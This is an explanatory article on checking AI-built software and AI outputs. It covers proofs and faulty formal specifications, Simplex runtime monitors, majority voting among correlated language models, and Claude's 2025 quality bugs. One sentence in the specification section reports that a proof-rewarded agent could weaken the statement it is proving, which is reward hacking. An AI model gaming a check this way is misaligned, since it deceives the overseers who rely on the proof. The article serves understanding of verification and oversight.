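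The guarantee covers only the statement that Claude proved. The proofs treat each program as a single thread running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They don't cover multithreaded programs, code that a program loads while running, or hardware faults, so a flipped bit could still crash a proved program. A library that reads 12 as 20 and then exits normally also satisfies the statement. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a "logic bug" as a violation of the implicit rules for how software should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

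### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A checker needs a formal statement to work from, and developers increasingly have a model write that too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark that asks models to translate mathematics into formal language. The original claim, that if 3^*x* = 5 then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51, is deliberately false, since the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's translation declared *x* to be a natural number. The condition 3^*x* = 5 is then never true, because 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. In logic, anything follows from a condition that can't be true, so the translated claim has a valid proof and a checker would be right to accept it.

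Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in stressing how hard this step is, but the figures they cite come from other researchers. In one study, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, leading models wrote formal descriptions of real software that scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in sync, it essentially reproduced the one in the appendix of the paper that introduced the method. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's own code.

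Tolmach and Klaus add that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement being proved instead of finding the bug, which would be a form of reward hacking.

Engineers can test a formal description against the real system. In the Anthropic project, Claude generated an interpreter for a subset of Python, along with a proof that it follows a formal description of the standard interpreter. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95% of cases and that the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

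Errors can also occur in software that a proof doesn't cover. Ten AI agents built a version of the compression library zlib in the language Lean and proved it correct. The programming blog kirancodes reports that fuzz tests still found crashes in it and a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the ordinary software that Lean programs need to run.

### Switching to a simpler controller in time

A machine that has to act within a fraction of a second can't wait for a proof of each action. Engineers can settle for a weaker guarantee, which is that the learned part may act badly as long as something else can still prevent an accident. The Simplex design, a form of runtime assurance, has three parts: a learned controller that normally drives the machine, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor repeats the same steps many times a second:

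1. It reads the machine's current state, such as its speed and position.
2. It calculates the worst state that the machine could reach if the learned controller stayed in charge until the next check and the simple one then took over, allowing for any delay.
3. If the simple controller could still avoid an accident from there, the learned controller carries on.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over now.

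The simple controller can always save the machine, however badly the learned controller behaves, if the machine starts in a state from which the simple controller can save it and the monitor never lets it leave such states.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor runs every 0.1 seconds. The brakes take 0.4 seconds to engage and then slow the car at 6 m/s². In the worst case, the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for the entire 0.5 seconds before the brakes engage.

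- During that time it covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s.
- To stop from that speed it needs 21² / (2 × 6) = 36.75 metres.

The total is 47 metres, so at this speed the monitor has to brake as soon as the obstacle is within 47 metres. The brakes alone can stop a car doing 20 m/s in 33.3 metres, but if the monitor waited until the obstacle was that close, the car would travel 8 metres before the brakes engaged and would hit the obstacle at almost 10 m/s.

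The guarantee also depends on the inputs to the calculation. On a wet road, where braking might reach only 4 m/s², the threshold should be about 65 metres. A monitor that always used 65 metres would be safe on both roads but would often brake unnecessarily.

The distance to the obstacle may itself come from a learned model. If that model overestimates distances by 10%, the monitor brakes when the obstacle is really 42.7 metres away, and in the worst case the car hits it at about 7 m/s. If the model misses the obstacle, the monitor doesn't brake. The Simplex design can contain any error in the learned controller, but it doesn't protect against errors in the information the monitor uses.

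### Tasks without a safe fallback

A car on a quiet road can fall back on stopping, but sudden braking on a busy motorway can cause a rear-end crash. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its simple fallback controller has to be good enough to keep it flying and land it. A surgical robot that freezes mid-operation may leave the patient in danger.

Many tasks that people give to language models have no simple controller to fall back on. People use a learned model to translate a novel or diagnose an illness because nobody knows how to write a small, verified program that does either even passably. The system can still refuse to answer or refer the question to a person. That is harmless if the user wanted a restaurant recommendation, but the delay may harm a user describing the symptoms of a heart attack. Default values can also do harm, as Cloudflare's bot scores of zero did.

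Conversations also lack an equivalent of the stopping distance. The harm from advice depends on what the reader does with it, so a monitor can't calculate when it will be too late to intervene. Harm from actions such as payments and emails is easier to prevent, because the last safe moment to intervene is just before the action. The surrounding program can hold each action until it passes a check or a person approves it.

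### Voting among several models

If a system has no standard for checking an answer, it can compare several answers with each other. Engineers proposed a version of this for ordinary software in 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. Writing *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as writing one, which largely confined the method to safety-critical systems, but language models have now made extra versions cheap.

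Voting works well if the errors are independent. Suppose three models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or if all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting therefore reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose that half of each model's errors are on questions that all three get wrong. These make up 5% of the questions. Each model independently gets another 5% wrong, which is 5.3% of the questions that remain, and the majority's error rate is

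0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058

or about 5.8%. More models of the same kind could never bring it below 5%. The table shows that shared errors also make agreement less informative.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three models agree | 73.0% | 85.8% |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% |

A system could trust the answers on which all its models agree and send the rest to a person. About one trusted answer in 700 would be wrong if the models' errors were independent, compared with about one in 17 if the models shared errors.

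### Separately written programs fail together

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and each version then went through a million tests. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, notes that many of them failed in exactly the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independence did not hold for this program. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later reported in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990) that each version was extremely reliable by itself, but that several failed together on substantially more inputs than expected.

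Programs written separately can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of those and on nothing else. Each program fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. But they fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25% of the total, which is a hundred times as many.

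Engineers can't easily prevent correlated failures or rule them out. Brilliant and colleagues thought that minor differences in how the versions were developed would do little to reduce such failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently when a system has to be extremely reliable. For instance, if two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in ten billion runs, and nobody can run enough tests to confirm that.

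### Language models share many of their errors

Different companies' language models learn from much of the same text, so we would expect them to share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had got wrong. On one benchmark, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of these questions. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. When models vote on an answer, replacing weak models with stronger ones therefore reduces the number of errors, but voting corrects a smaller share of the errors that the stronger models still make.

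*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) compares the best of 15 models with a majority vote of all 15. The best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly and the vote only 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the researchers could identify the best model only after marking the answers, and the vote included weaker models. But a company with a similar set of marked questions can pick the best model the same way.

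Averaging forecasts runs into the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they always moved together. If three forecasters' errors are equally large and have correlation *ρ*, the error of their average is typically

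√((1 + 2*ρ*)/3)

times as large as the error of one. At *ρ* = 0.77, averaging reduces the error by only 8%. Human forecasters usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2 the reduction is 32%. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but that applies to people as well.

Calculations that assume independence can be far too optimistic. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, report that voting among up to 13 runs of cheap models, each wrong 5% of the time, reduced errors in business tasks to 3.4 per million. They work for Lyzr, which develops AI agents. They measured an error correlation of 0.18 for repeated runs of one model with random sampling and about 0.08 for models from different companies. Their own formula for correlated errors limits the error rate to

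(1 − *ρ*) × (error rate if independent) + *ρ* × (error rate of one model)

For 13 runs, the first term is about one in a million. With *ρ* = 0.08, the second is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the reported 3.4. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the true rate may be lower, but the theory doesn't support the reported rate. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the models share.

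### Faults that appear only in averages

Some faults make answers slightly worse without making any single answer look suspicious. The three bugs that affected Claude in August and September 2025 were mostly of this kind. The table summarises Anthropic's account of them.

| Bug | Effect | Dates | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Short requests went to servers set up for very long texts | From 5 August; fix began 4 September | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
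| Output corruption | Tokens that didn't belong occasionally got a high probability | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Faulty token selection | The code sometimes discarded the most probable token | From 25 August; rolled back 4 and 12 September | Not published |

The routing error affected a much smaller share of requests on other companies' clouds, at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. On Anthropic's own service, a routine change on 29 August to how the company spread traffic across its servers caused the error to affect more requests. Retrying often failed for the same reason as the first attempt, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server.

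Of the other two bugs, output corruption affected Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic confirmed the token-selection bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too.

A simple check could have caught some of the corrupted output, and Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters. Answers from the wrong server were harder to catch because they contained nothing as obvious as an unexpected character.

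Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and released changes to a small group first. It later concluded that it had depended too much on noisy evaluations. Noise can hide a bug of this size. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, and a bug affects 0.8% of requests and makes half of the otherwise correct answers to them wrong. The score drops by about 0.3 percentage points. On 1,000 randomly chosen questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. Reducing that variation to half the size of the drop would take more than 60,000 questions.

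By the same calculation, a bug that affected 16% of requests would lower the score by more than six points. A moderately large test would detect that if it ran on the servers customers were using at the time. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, partly to catch routing errors like this one.

Users noticed the decline, but their reports were hard to interpret because the symptoms differed between platforms and many people saw no problem. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change to traffic. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when its staff can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the faulty answers. The company is developing tools for investigating complaints within those rules, and it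 has asked users to keep reporting bad answers because its own tests may miss them.
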